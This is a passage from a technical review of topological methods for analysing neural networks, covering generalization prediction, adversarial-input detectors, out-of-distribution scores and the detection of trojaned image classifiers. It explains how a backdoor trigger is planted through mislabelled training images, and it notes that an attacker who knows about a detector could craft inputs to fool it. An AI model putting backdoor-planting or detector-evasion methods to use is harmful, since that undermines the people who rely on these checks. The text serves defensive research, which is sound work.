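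R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a network's gap, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average gap. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A negative score means that the regression did worse than that guess.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best persistence summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | 0.97 | 0.89 |
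| BrAIn | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The persistence summaries rank second in both groups. With an R² of 0.93, the typical error is about a quarter of what guessing the average would give, compared with about two-thirds at 0.56. Always Generalize, which involves no topology, is the only measure with an R² close to 0.9 or above in both groups.

### How the winning summary was chosen

The two entries in the top row of the table belong to different summaries. On CIFAR-10, the best of the 33 candidates used the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths, with their squares, in both dimensions. On SVHN, the best candidate used only the averages and standard deviations, in dimension 1. Ballester and colleagues picked each winner by its score and then compared it with the rivals on the same splits, while each rival had only one measure.

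The highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If all 33 candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the best would on average score about two standard errors above its true value. The ten scores on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.13. The standard error of their mean would be 0.04 if the splits were independent and could be as much as 0.13 if they mostly repeated the same evidence, so luck could add between 0.08 and 0.27 to the best candidate's score.

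The true inflation is probably smaller because the candidates overlap heavily. Two of the eleven combinations are even equivalent, since a linear regression on average life and midlife makes exactly the same predictions as one on average birth and death.

The splits are not independent, since they all divide the same 96 networks. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed that the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can be much too narrow, because each data point is used for both fitting and testing. So 0.13 is not a margin of error for new networks.

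A simple correction is to use the same summary for both groups. The averages and standard deviations in dimension 1 score 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on SVHN. Adding squares gives 0.43 and 0.92. With either summary, the SVHN result holds, but persistence falls slightly behind BrAIn on CIFAR-10. Significance tests by Ballester and colleagues are consistent with this. Their best summary on CIFAR-10 did not differ significantly from BrAIn there (p = 0.23), and on SVHN it did not differ significantly from any of the three competing methods. The summary that scored best on SVHN did outperform Always Generalize and BrAIn on that dataset.

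The comparison disadvantages the rival measures in one respect. Each entered the regression as one number with one slope, so a measure that ranks networks correctly can still score a low R² if its relation to the generalization gap is curved. The persistence summary that scored best on CIFAR-10 had 16 entries, 12 of them informative (in dimension 0 all births are zero). Interpex's score of −0.05 therefore shows that a linear fit on its measure predicts the gap poorly for these networks, but not that the measure ranks them badly.

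### Why average positions predict better than long lifetimes

In most applications of persistent homology, the long-lived points are the interesting ones. For points sampled from a circle with some error, the diagram in dimension 1 has one long-lived loop, which is the circle, and some short-lived loops that are artifacts of the sample. The stability theorem supports this focus on long-lived points, since small errors can create only short-lived ones.

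On the competition networks, the ten longest lifetimes were among the worst predictors of the generalization gap. Persistence entropy, which gives short-lived points little weight, also did poorly on SVHN. The best results came from the average and spread of all the points, most of which may be short-lived. Ballester and colleagues conclude that short-lived points are not irrelevant to the gap.

A loop's lifetime does not show where the loop lies in the persistence diagram. Loops at (0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.9) both have a lifetime of 0.1, but every neuron in the first correlates with its neighbours at 0.9 or more, while the second forms only at a correlation of 0.2. Average birth and death distinguish the two loops, whereas lifetimes and the entropy do not.

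The problem is different in dimension 0, where the ten longest lifetimes belong to the ten most isolated neurons or clusters out of 3,000. These outliers may have little to do with how the network usually works. The average death is the total weight of the minimum spanning tree divided by the number of its edges, so every neuron contributes to it.

Each short-lived loop may be an accident of the 2,000 images used, in which case a different sample would produce different loops. But the average position of thousands of such loops can stay much the same from one sample to the next. The stability theorem does not guarantee this in dimension 1, so it has to be tested empirically, and the high scores on SVHN suggest that it holds for that dataset.

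The successful summaries, then, measure roughly how strongly neurons correlate with their nearest neighbours and how much this varies across the network. This is a fairly ordinary statistical property, and it does not depend on any individual hole.

### The redundancy explanation

Ballester and colleagues argue that a network should generalize better when its deaths in dimension 0 have a high mean and a low standard deviation. High deaths mean that neurons correlate weakly even with their closest neighbours, so few neurons duplicate one another. In their view, a network with little duplication has learned more distinct features, which gives it more expressive power and should improve its generalization. The standard deviation matters because a high mean alone could hide a large cluster of near-duplicates among many isolated neurons.

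Their reading of loops leads to the same prediction, that late deaths should go with a small gap.

High deaths do imply little duplication, at least for linear duplication, but the later steps are much weaker. A network could memorize its 1,000 training images with 1,000 neurons, each of which responds to a different image and outputs zero for all others. On a sample of 2,000 images that includes the training set, the correlation between any two of these neurons is −1/1999, so every distance is 0.9995. All deaths in dimension 0 are then equal and almost as high as they can be. Under the proposed reading this diagram is ideal, even though these neurons would output zero for every new image.

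Real networks are not this extreme, but the example suggests another explanation for high deaths. A rarely active neuron will usually have low correlations with all the others, whether or not the feature it responds to is useful, so a high average death may reflect sparse activity. At least a third of each sample consists of neurons that never came first on any image, and some of these may well be rarely active.

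Greater expressive power can also worsen generalization, which undermines the last step of the explanation. A more expressive network can fit chance patterns in its training data more closely, which widens the generalization gap. Classical learning theory treats expressive power as a danger for this reason. Large neural networks often generalize better than that theory predicts, but this shows only that expressive power need not do harm, while the explanation requires that it improve generalization.

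None of this refutes the observed association, which could have another cause, such as a training setting that lowers both the correlations and the generalization gap. The group later tested this directly by using training penalties to lower the correlations and checking whether the gap shrank.

### How much of the result is depth

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death, the networks clustered clearly by depth. The CIFAR-10 networks separated into those with one block of convolutional layers and those with three, and the SVHN networks into those with six, nine and twelve convolutional layers. The researchers acknowledge that depth strongly influences the gap in these collections.

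This makes the R² scores hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks of three depths have average gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points, and that within each depth the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the three groups are of equal size, a predictor that recognizes only the depth scores

R² = 16.7 / (16.7 + 1) ≈ 0.94,

although it cannot distinguish two networks of the same depth. This is about what the persistence summaries achieve on SVHN. No one needs a persistence diagram to find out how many layers a network has.

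A persistence diagram could easily indicate a network's depth for reasons unrelated to learning. Ballester and colleagues say that 3,000 neurons can be less than 1% of a modern network, which implies that they count each position of a convolutional filter as a separate neuron. Neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches of the image, so their activations tend to correlate. Adding layers changes the number of positions and how much their patches overlap, and this alone will shift births and deaths in the diagram.

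Another of their findings is compatible with this view. They recomputed the diagrams using test images of a single class, such as cats or ships. For most of the networks with the highest and lowest accuracies, the diagrams looked much like the originals. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates unbalanced data. But if the diagrams change little with the input images, the architecture may have a large influence on them.

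The competition's organizers had anticipated this problem and scored entries by conditional mutual information, which counts only what a measure adds once the training settings, including depth, are known. R² over a whole collection does not control for those settings, so the competing methods' scores in the table may reflect the same depth effect. BrAIn's and Interpex's results on SVHN are no better controlled for depth than those of persistence.

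Ballester and colleagues claim that among networks with the same number of convolutions, higher average deaths and lower standard deviations go with a smaller generalization gap. This claim matters most, but it rests on scatter plots, without a separate R² for each depth. If the 54 SVHN networks are divided equally by depth, each group has about 18, and a regression with four predictors tested on half of a group would be very uncertain. On CIFAR-10, networks with the same number of convolutional blocks can still differ in their number of fully connected layers. Comparing a regression on depth alone with one on both depth and the diagram would show how much the diagram adds.

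### Agreement between the studies

The two regression studies are closely related because average life (λ) and midlife (μ) contain the same information as average birth and death. Average birth is μ − λ/2 and average death is μ + λ/2. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* found that the gap rises with μ and falls with λ, so later births must go with larger gaps. For deaths, the two effects oppose each other. Ballester and colleagues found that later deaths go with smaller gaps. Taking the average correlations of 0.82 for μ and −0.76 for λ at face value, the two studies are consistent only if λ varies at least 2.2 times as much as μ from network to network.

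If the two studies disagree, there are several possible reasons. The earlier study has a vertex for each filter, while the later one has a vertex for each sampled neuron. The gaps in the earlier study differ largely because of the dataset and the amount of training data, and those in the later study because of the architecture and training settings. The earlier paper is also ambiguous about how it measures distance. Its formula uses the correlation itself, where one minus the correlation would be expected. Taken literally, the formula would connect the least correlated filters first, so a low midlife would mean weak correlation and the studies would agree on this point. However, the surrounding text describes the connected filters as the highly correlated ones.

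Independent replication would help to settle this. Corneanu, Madadi and Escalera are authors of all three studies, so the evidence comes largely from one group. *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning* (2022) tests a topological predictor of generalization on 50 image classifiers of the ResNet family, also using only training data. But its points are inputs, as represented in the last layer, rather than neurons, so its results cannot confirm or refute a claim about correlation graphs. The classifiers again differ in depth, with 32, 56 or 110 layers.

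In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu return to the comparison with brain connectivity, aiming to make networks interpretable. Ballester and colleagues call for experiments on other architectures and tasks. The six competition groups they did not use would be a natural place to start, with the summary fixed in advance.

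## Activation graphs and single inputs: observations of how a network responds

Every input produces its own activation graph and persistence diagram, so activation graphs can show that a particular image is unusual. A correlation graph cannot, because it summarizes a network over a whole dataset. Comparing inputs within one network also avoids the main weakness of the generalization studies, since all the inputs pass through the same layers and differences between their diagrams cannot come from depth.

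Differences between diagrams can easily come from the input itself. The first layer multiplies its weights by the pixels, so a bright image and a dark one produce different diagrams whatever the network has learned. A classifier already gives each class a probability as well, so a diagram is worth computing only if it provides information that the pixels and these probabilities do not.

### Subgraphs of a whole network

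Gebhart and colleagues use a graph that covers the whole network, including the input pixels. They record the birth and death of each connected component, and also the list of connections that make it up, which they call a persistent subgraph.

A subgraph might begin as one pixel linked to one position of a convolutional filter. As weaker connections are added, it merges with others and grows to include separate parts of the image and the later neurons that combine them. Gebhart and colleagues treat a long lifetime as a sign that a subgraph matters to the network as a whole. They expect that in a well-trained network, the component that never dies will contain the output neuron of the correct class.

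To compare two inputs, they list every connection that occurs in the subgraphs of either one. Each input then gets a vector with one entry per connection. The entry is zero if the connection is missing from that input's subgraphs, and otherwise it is

lifetime of the subgraph × weight of the edge.

The lifetime-weighted distance measures how much the two vectors differ. In the two-by-two layer used earlier, the input (2, 1) has a component that consists of the connection from a₁ to b₂. This component is born at 2 and dies at 1, so its lifetime is 1. Its edge has weight 2, so the entry for that connection is 2.

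This distance uses much more information than the persistence diagram contains, because the diagram has no neuron labels. Good results with this distance show that the activation graph carries information about the input, but not that the diagram does.

### Classifying images by their subgraphs

Gebhart and colleagues trained small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format). Some networks used ReLU and others used the sigmoid function, which keeps every activation between 0 and 1. The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that works from pairwise comparisons, on the lifetime-weighted distances alone.

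They also gave this classifier 2,000 adversarial examples, made with two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The examples include only successful attacks, so the network misclassifies all of them.

| Dataset and network | Network's accuracy | Subgraph classifier's accuracy | True class recovered from adversarial examples |
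|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

The subgraph classifier roughly matches the network in three cases and scores 8 points lower in the fourth. Gebhart and colleagues did not tune the classifier and expect a better one to score higher. They conclude that the subgraphs capture the pathways that matter to the task, and that an attacked network still holds most of the information about what the image really shows.

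The pixels alone could explain much of this. The graph includes the input layer, where a connection's weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel. MNIST digits are also easy to classify from their pixels. Matching each digit to the training image with the most similar pixels gives the right answer about 95% of the time, better than any subgraph result in the table. Gebhart and colleagues do not report a classifier trained on pixels for comparison. They found that images of the same class group together less tightly by subgraph than by pixels, so converting an image to subgraphs seems to lose some information about its class.

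The recovery of the true class is even less surprising. An adversarial example is designed to look almost identical to the original image, so anything computed mainly from its pixels should still indicate the original class. The classifier also had the advantage of training on the full set of unaltered images, which seems to have included the originals of the adversarial examples. If so, finding the training image with the nearest pixels would recover almost every label, and 70.3% is a rather low score.

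One experiment measured the distance between the diagrams themselves. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on a sigmoid network, the distance between the diagrams of the original and altered images grew almost in proportion to the largest change in any pixel. The distance therefore reflects how much an image has changed, but a random change of the same size might produce an equally large distance.

### Attacks that follow the image's own structure

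Gebhart and colleagues also studied how an attack affects activations inside the network. If the network classifies an altered image of a 3 as an 8, the alteration might have activated the same connections that a real 8 activates. To test this, they identified the connections that appeared in the altered image's subgraphs but not in the original's, and looked for them in the subgraphs of ordinary images from every class.

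In the three kinds of network, 100%, 89% and 80% of adversarial examples had subgraphs with more connections than those of the original images. The added connections did not occur mostly in the target class in any of the networks, including the AlexNet variant trained on CIFAR-10, which is evidence against the idea that attacks imitate that class. Gebhart and colleagues conclude that an attack travels along the structure that the original image already activates, and that its effects build up until they change the output.

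The negative finding, that the added connections are not typical of the target class, is better supported than the positive one, though it covers only connections that enter the subgraphs. The evidence for the positive finding, that the attack uses the image's own structure, is mainly the overlap between the two graphs. But two nearly identical images will share most of their graphs whether or not the attack depends on the shared part. Random noise of equal size also changed the subgraphs, so such changes aren't specific to attacks.

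### Under-used connections

*An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* starts from the observation that engineers can often delete most of a network's weights after training without losing accuracy. Goibert and colleagues infer that ordinary inputs depend on a small set of important connections, which they call highway edges. They propose that attacks work through the remaining connections, which training has left more or less unused.

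To find the unused connections, they compare each weight with its random starting value before training and compute

growth = |final weight| − |initial weight|.

The method keeps only the connections that grew least. For a LeNet trained on MNIST, it keeps 2.5% of the connections in every layer. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it keeps 30%, but only in the last convolutional and fully connected layers. The selected connections are the same for every input, whereas Gebhart and colleagues study different connections for each image. Selecting fewer connections also makes the graph much smaller, so the method can handle deeper networks.

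In the dimension-0 diagram of the remaining graph, each neuron enters together with its first edge. On MNIST, adversarial inputs produced diagrams with more points than clean inputs did. The number of points can vary only because of this entry rule. In the two-by-two layer, the input (2, 1) starts two separate components, whereas (2, 0.1) starts only one because each new edge attaches to the existing component. A higher count therefore means that strong activity starts in more separate places, which fits the idea that an attack makes activity more diffuse.

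Counting points is not enough on harder datasets, so Goibert and colleagues built a detector that uses the whole diagram. They project its points onto 50 lines, compare the sorted projections of two diagrams along each line, and average the differences. This gives the sliced Wasserstein distance SW, which they turn into a similarity score:

k = exp(−SW / 2σ²).

The score is 1 for identical diagrams and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by σ. A one-class support vector machine, trained only on clean inputs, then flags inputs whose diagrams fall outside the normal range.

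### How well the detector works

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Against a weak PGD attack on the SVHN network, the diagram detector had an AUC of 87.3%. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which is based on how closely an input's neighbours surround it in the network's activations, reached 77.6%. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the activations lie from the average for each class, reached 71.2%.

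Goibert and colleagues tested three attacks on four datasets, and the diagram detector matched or outperformed two competing detectors throughout. One of the attacks, Boundary, uses only the network's decisions, not its inner workings. The diagram detector also did well on attacks prepared against a different copy of the network. On networks already trained to resist attacks, it lost almost no accuracy, while the other two detectors lost more.

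Goibert and colleagues also tested a detector that uses the weights of the same selected connections without computing a diagram. It did about as well as the two established detectors on the small LeNets but worse on the ResNets. This is some of the best evidence that the diagram itself helps, since this detector and the diagram detector start from the same graph. The comparison slightly favors the diagram detector, because they chose the share of connections that suited it and used that share for both. On the two simplest datasets, the number of points in the diagram worked as well as the full diagram.

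On CIFAR-100, the detector identified PGD attacks better than local intrinsic dimensionality did, but both methods were close to guessing against the Carlini–Wagner and Boundary attacks. This was true even though Goibert and colleagues had adjusted the settings to each attack, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack in advance. They lacked this network's initial weights, so they selected connections by final weight instead, which may have been less suitable.

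### Can both accounts of attacks be right?

Gebhart and colleagues say that attacks exploit the image's own dominant structure, while Goibert and colleagues say that attacks exploit neglected connections. The accounts are at least partly compatible, because an altered image could keep most of the original's strong connections while adding activity along weak ones. The added connections that Gebhart and colleagues found, which belonged to no particular class, might be these weak ones. Neither group measured how many of the added connections had grown little during training, which would settle the question.

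An attack cannot send activity along a neuron's neglected connections alone. It can only change which neurons are active, and doubling a neuron's activation doubles the weight of every edge leaving it, whether or not training strengthened that edge. Restricting the graph to neglected connections gives more influence to neurons that have many of them, and those may be the neurons that an attack disturbs.

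On the CIFAR-10 network, a detector built on neglected connections worked better than one built on well-trained ones. This shows where an attack is easiest to detect, but the attack may succeed through other connections. To test whether the neglected connections are responsible, researchers could run an altered image through the network while holding those connections' contributions at their values for the original image. If the network then gave the right answer, the neglected connections would be responsible for the attack's success.

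Goibert and colleagues tried deleting neglected connections from the MNIST network. A deletion level of around 67% seemed to make it more resistant to PGD. They support the idea with a theorem that, in ReLU networks, the sensitivity of an output to a pixel is the sum, over all active paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. Deleting paths can shrink this sum, but it can also make the network more sensitive, because the products can be positive or negative and partly cancel.

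### Attackers who know about the detector

Neither group reports testing its detector against an attacker who knew about it. Goibert and colleagues call some of their attacks "white-box", but the term means that the attacker has full access to the classifier. The attacks try to fool only the classifier, and the detector then examines the results.

A real attacker could try to fool both the network and the detector, and persistence diagrams don't make this especially hard. Each birth and death is the weight of a particular edge, so an attacker can work out how to change the pixels to bring the diagram closer to a normal one, and add this aim to the attack. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors with attacks designed against them. The AUCs above therefore measure detection only against attackers who are unaware of the detector or ignore it.

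### Topological Uncertainty

Lacombe and colleagues wanted to detect not only attacks but any input that activates a trained network in an unfamiliar way, without retraining the network. Computing their score, Topological Uncertainty, takes four steps.

1. For an input x, compute the diagram of each pair of consecutive layers, which is the sorted list of spanning-tree weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_N.
2. Do the same for the training inputs and group them by the class that the network predicts. For each layer and class, average the largest weights, then the second largest, and so on. The result is an average diagram.
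3. Find the class k that the network predicts for x. In each layer ℓ, compute the distance between the diagram of x and the average diagram for class k, whose weights are w̄₁, …, w̄_N:

 Dist² = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)².

4. Average these distances over the L layers: TU(x) = (1/L) Σ Dist_ℓ.

Suppose a class has two training inputs to the two-by-two layer, (2, 1) and (2, 0.1), with the diagrams {3, 2, 1} and {2, 1, 0.3}. The average diagram is {2.5, 1.5, 0.65}, and each training input is about 0.46 away from it. A new input (4, 1) has the diagram {4, 3, 2} and scores about 1.45. The network would count as more uncertain about this input, although the only difference is that one incoming activation is larger than usual.

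Lacombe and colleagues first considered measuring the distance to the most similar training input, but chose averages because storing a diagram for every training input takes too much space. An average can represent a class poorly when the class contains two distinct kinds of image. If half the class has diagrams near {1, 1, 1} and the other half near {9, 9, 9}, the average is {5, 5, 5}. Every normal member then scores about 4, while a strange input with the diagram {5, 5, 5} scores 0.

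Replacing the average with an empty diagram gives a score similar to neural persistence, an earlier measure that uses only the network's weights.

### Choosing among trained networks

Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to tell apart a different pair of MNIST digits. They then took 200 new images from one pair of digits, treated the labels as unknown, and asked which networks would classify the images well. To find out, they averaged each network's Topological Uncertainty over the images. A low average suggests that the network was trained on similar images.

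The mean accuracy of the five networks with the lowest averages differed from that of the five with the highest by 14.8 percentage points on MNIST and 12.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Ranking the networks instead by confidence, the probability that a network gives to its predicted class, produced differences of 6.6 and 4.7 points.

Topological Uncertainty is clearly the better guide here, but still a weak one. Lacombe and colleagues estimate that a perfectly reliable score would give a difference of about 50 points. The measure also doesn't directly show how often the top-ranked network is the right one, which is what a user would want to know. For images of 0 and 1, the network trained on those digits had a low score and high accuracy.

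### Unfamiliar inputs and a baseline that points the wrong way

Lacombe and colleagues next tested whether the score separates training data from other kinds of data. Two of the training datasets, MUTAG and COX2, contain molecules described as graphs, and the researchers generated random "fake" versions of each. They gave a third network, trained on CIFAR-10, images from other collections (including DTD, a set of textures) and pure noise.

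The rival method flags an input as unfamiliar when the network's confidence is low. Its AUCs are often far below 50%, which means that in those cases the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about its training data. Flagging high-confidence inputs instead turns an AUC of 1.7% into 98.3%. The reversed-confidence column below adds this calculation to the published figures.

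| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Low confidence flagged | High confidence flagged | Topological Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Fake MUTAG | 1.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| COX2 | Fake COX2 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| COX2 | MUTAG | 1.1% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 54.9% | 45.1% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 58.3% | 41.7% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 27.6% | 72.4% | 65.8% |
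| CIFAR-10 | DTD | 32.6% | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 31.8% | 68.2% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 27.2% | 72.8% | 88.2% |

Reversed confidence beats Topological Uncertainty on SVHN and DTD, and comes within 1.5 points of it in three of the four molecule tests. So the large gaps in the published comparison arise mostly because the baseline ranks inputs in the wrong order. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline's assumption fails on the molecules, but they do not test the reversed score.

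On CIFAR-10, reversing confidence helps with four of the unfamiliar datasets and hurts with the other two. A user wouldn't know in advance which direction is right, so they couldn't rely on reversed confidence. Topological Uncertainty doesn't have this problem, because it measures distance from the average in any direction.

Confidence can have the same advantage, however, if a detector flags values that are unusually high or low compared with the training data. On average, only 1.7% of MUTAG's training graphs have a higher confidence than a fake graph. Counting both extremes at most doubles this share, so the two-sided detector would have an AUC of at least 96.6%. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 97.2% for fake COX2 graphs and 97.8% for MUTAG graphs given to the COX2 network. It gives no useful bound for the other rows, where Topological Uncertainty may keep its lead.

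The molecule tests are also easier than they look. Lacombe and colleagues describe each molecule by 40 numbers, 30 of which are eigenvalues computed from its connections, with zeros filling the gaps when a molecule has too few vertices. MUTAG molecules have 17.9 vertices on average and COX2 molecules have 41.2, so counting the zeros would often be enough to tell them apart.

The fake graphs are meant to have as many edges as the real ones, but the printed formula connects each pair of n vertices with probability m/n², where m is the intended number of edges. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the formula gives only about half the intended edges. With MUTAG's averages, about a third of the vertices would have no connections, which never happens in a molecule. If the experiment followed the printed formula, the fakes could be identified by their unconnected vertices, without a neural network.

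The image results are more informative and more mixed. Topological Uncertainty does well on digits, clothing and noise, which all look very different from CIFAR-10's colour photographs. It is much weaker on SVHN and DTD, which consist of real photographs, and Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that it performs poorly on DTD.

All of these tests use the training data as the familiar inputs, including the inputs used to compute the average diagrams. A network in use receives new inputs, and if those of a familiar kind score higher than the training inputs, the detector will raise more false alarms than these AUCs suggest.

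Lacombe and colleagues also tested an MNIST network on Fashion-MNIST. For the confidence method, they report an AUC of 64% and no false positives at a true positive rate of 95%. These figures cannot both be right, because a detector that catches 95% of positives with no false positives has an AUC of at least 95%. Topological Uncertainty reached an AUC of 98%.

### Corrupted images

Lacombe and colleagues next took 1,000 MNIST test images and inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in each. As the number of inverted pixels rose, Topological Uncertainty increased and the network's accuracy fell sharply, while its confidence stayed close to 100%. They suggest that operators could track the score over each day's inputs and treat a sudden change as a warning. With blurred images, confidence fell along with accuracy, so tracking confidence would also have given a warning.

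This experiment is a better test than the previous one because it uses new images. But inverting random pixels brightens a mostly black image. Inverting 100 pixels raises the average brightness of MNIST images from about 0.13 to about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who tracked average brightness would also notice the change, without looking inside the network. The result shows that monitoring confidence can miss a serious problem, but not that detecting the problem requires topology.

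### Follow-up studies

Several studies from 2025 extend this work. In one, Yeh and Yang draw a Bayesian network's weights 30 times and score each input by how much its diagrams vary across the draws. They then test whether two sets of inputs have the same distribution of scores. In every pairing of a training dataset with a different dataset, the p-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05. (They list CIFAR-10 images given to the SVHN network as an exception, but the p-value they print is 0.026.) When the Fashion-MNIST network received more Fashion-MNIST images, the p-value was 0.053, so the test nearly gave a false alarm.

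The test works on whole sets of inputs, which are much easier to judge than a single input. It would also be easy to tell a set of handwritten digits from a set of photographs using the pixels alone. Yeh and Yang mention standard tests for comparing two sets of data but do not run them.

Fukushima and Kamata (2025), in *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference*, apply the score to networks that infer the equation of state of neutron stars from the masses and radii of 20 stars. The equation of state describes how pressure rises with density inside the stars. They make one average diagram from inputs the network handled well and another from inputs it got wrong. If a new input's diagram is closer to the average for wrong answers, they count the input as a likely failure.

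The test set had 1,000 inputs, half of them failures, and the best network classified more than 90% of the set correctly. Performance depended heavily on the network's shape. A network with four hidden layers of equal width was much worse than the others at recognizing failures, and Fukushima and Kamata could not explain why.

In normal use, only 10–20% of the answers were wrong. If 15% are wrong and the method is right 90% of the time for both kinds of input, it would flag 13.5 real failures and 8.5 correct answers per 100 inputs, so nearly four in ten warnings would be false. The method also needs examples of known failures, and anyone who has those could train an ordinary classifier on the same activations. Fukushima and Kamata describe Topological Uncertainty as a complement to established detectors, but they do not compare it with any.

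Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, raise the more basic objection that a graph joining only consecutive layers leaves out skip connections, which many modern networks use to carry activations past one or more layers. This objection applies to Topological Uncertainty as Lacombe and colleagues define it. But a graph of the whole network can include skip connections, and Goibert and colleagues define their graph for every pair of connected layers.

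Datta and colleagues instead treat each input as a point, given by its activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet. They find that topological features have longer average lifetimes for unfamiliar inputs than for training or test inputs, and interpret this as a failure of the network to simplify the shape of unfamiliar data. In dimension 0, though, longer lifetimes mean only that neighbouring points are farther apart. The result also describes a collection of inputs, so it does not yet provide a way to flag a single unfamiliar input.

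Researchers have also tracked graphs of neurons in reinforcement learning agents, both during training and from frame to frame as a trained agent acts. They counted higher-dimensional holes, such as enclosed cavities, and associated them with more complex behaviour. Training changes both an agent's behaviour and its activations, so the number of holes and the complexity of the behaviour could increase together even if the holes play no part in the behaviour.

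## Controlled experiments: planted backdoors and training penalties

The networks in the generalization studies differed in depth, width and training settings, any of which could have shifted their persistence diagrams. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling how the networks differ. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, planted a backdoor in half of their networks and checked whether the diagrams changed. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, used a training penalty to alter the diagrams and measured the effect on accuracy.

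### Clean and trojaned networks

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and mislabels them. For example, the attacker might put a small white λ in the corner of some 9s and label them 0. The trained network then classifies ordinary 9s correctly but classifies a 9 with a λ as a 0.

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 image classifiers on ordinary MNIST digits and 70 more on a version of the dataset that included images containing a backdoor trigger. The two groups have the same architecture and classify ordinary digits about equally well, so depth and accuracy can't explain a difference between their persistence diagrams.

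The researchers ran a mixture of ordinary and triggered images through every network and built its correlation graph. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − corr, without taking the absolute value, so perfectly anticorrelated neurons are at distance 2 instead of 0. Trojaned networks had a lower average death value in dimension 0 than clean networks, and their longest-lived loop in dimension 1 lasted longer. Both p-values round to zero at three decimals.

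Zheng and colleagues suggest that a trojaned network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, which makes more neurons active and so more likely to correlate. The trigger could also raise correlations more directly, as a common cause. For example, suppose two otherwise uncorrelated neurons each have variance 1, and the trigger appears in a fifth of the images and raises both activations by 2. It adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64 to the covariance and to each variance, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.64/1.64, or 0.39. In a clean network, the trigger has little effect on activations, so the neurons lack this common cause.

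Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison using ordinary images with small pixel changes instead of triggered images, and both summaries still differed significantly. Triggered images therefore don't fully explain the difference. The backdoor, or the training that produced it, affects both summaries even when the trigger is absent.

The design doesn't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of training on marked images, which the clean networks never saw. A third group, trained on the same marked images with correct labels, would show how much of the difference between trojaned and clean networks comes from the marks alone, but Zheng and colleagues report no such group.

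### A backdoor in eight neurons

A small constructed example shows how a trigger can create a loop. The data form four clusters at the corners of a square. Ordinary data occupy the bottom two corners, and a clean network separates them by horizontal position. The trigger moves a point to the top of the square and reverses its label, so the trojaned network must use vertical position as well.

Each network has two hidden layers of four neurons that output 0 or 1. In the clean network, every neuron depends only on left and right, so any two are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated, and there is no loop. In the trojaned network, the first layer has one neuron each for left, right, top and bottom, and the second has one for each corner. The top-left neuron has a correlation of 0.577 with both the top and left neurons, and the other corners follow the same pattern. These links form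 a ring of eight neurons. When the remaining correlations are included, the network has one loop, with a birth of 0.42, a death of 1.33 and a lifetime of 0.91.

The paper states that the bottleneck distance between the two networks' diagrams is at least 0.9. But an unpaired loop contributes only half its lifetime to this distance, so the correct value is about 0.46. The loops also depend on how the distance between neurons is defined. With absolute correlations, the same eight neurons produce three loops, each running from 0.42 to 0.67.

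The loop arises because the network combines two properties of the input in every possible way. A network trained without a backdoor to recognize the four corners would contain the same loop. In this example, the loop indicates a more complicated task, and a backdoor is just one reason the task might be more complicated.

### Edges from shallow to deep layers

Zheng and colleagues traced the longest-lived loops back to neurons. In trojaned networks, the loop contained an edge joining a layer near the input to one near the output, which they hardly ever saw in clean networks. They call this edge a short cut and compare it to a reflex, because an early neuron detects the trigger and a late neuron changes the prediction.

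The results are more modest in the paper's supplement, where Zheng and colleagues used only triggered images and counted how many layers each edge crosses. The top 1,000 merging edges in dimension 0 crossed more layers on average in trojaned networks (p < 0.001). The difference was weaker for loops (p = 0.017), measured by the longest edge in each of the 500 most persistent loops. Only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had notably long edges in their top loops, although the backdoor worked in all 70.

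Such an edge also doesn't show that a signal skipped the layers in between, because the two neurons may both respond to the trigger.

### The detector

Zheng and colleagues then built a detector. They reduced each network's diagram to 12 persistence summaries and trained a small neural network on the summaries of networks known to be clean or trojaned, so that it could classify a network as one or the other.

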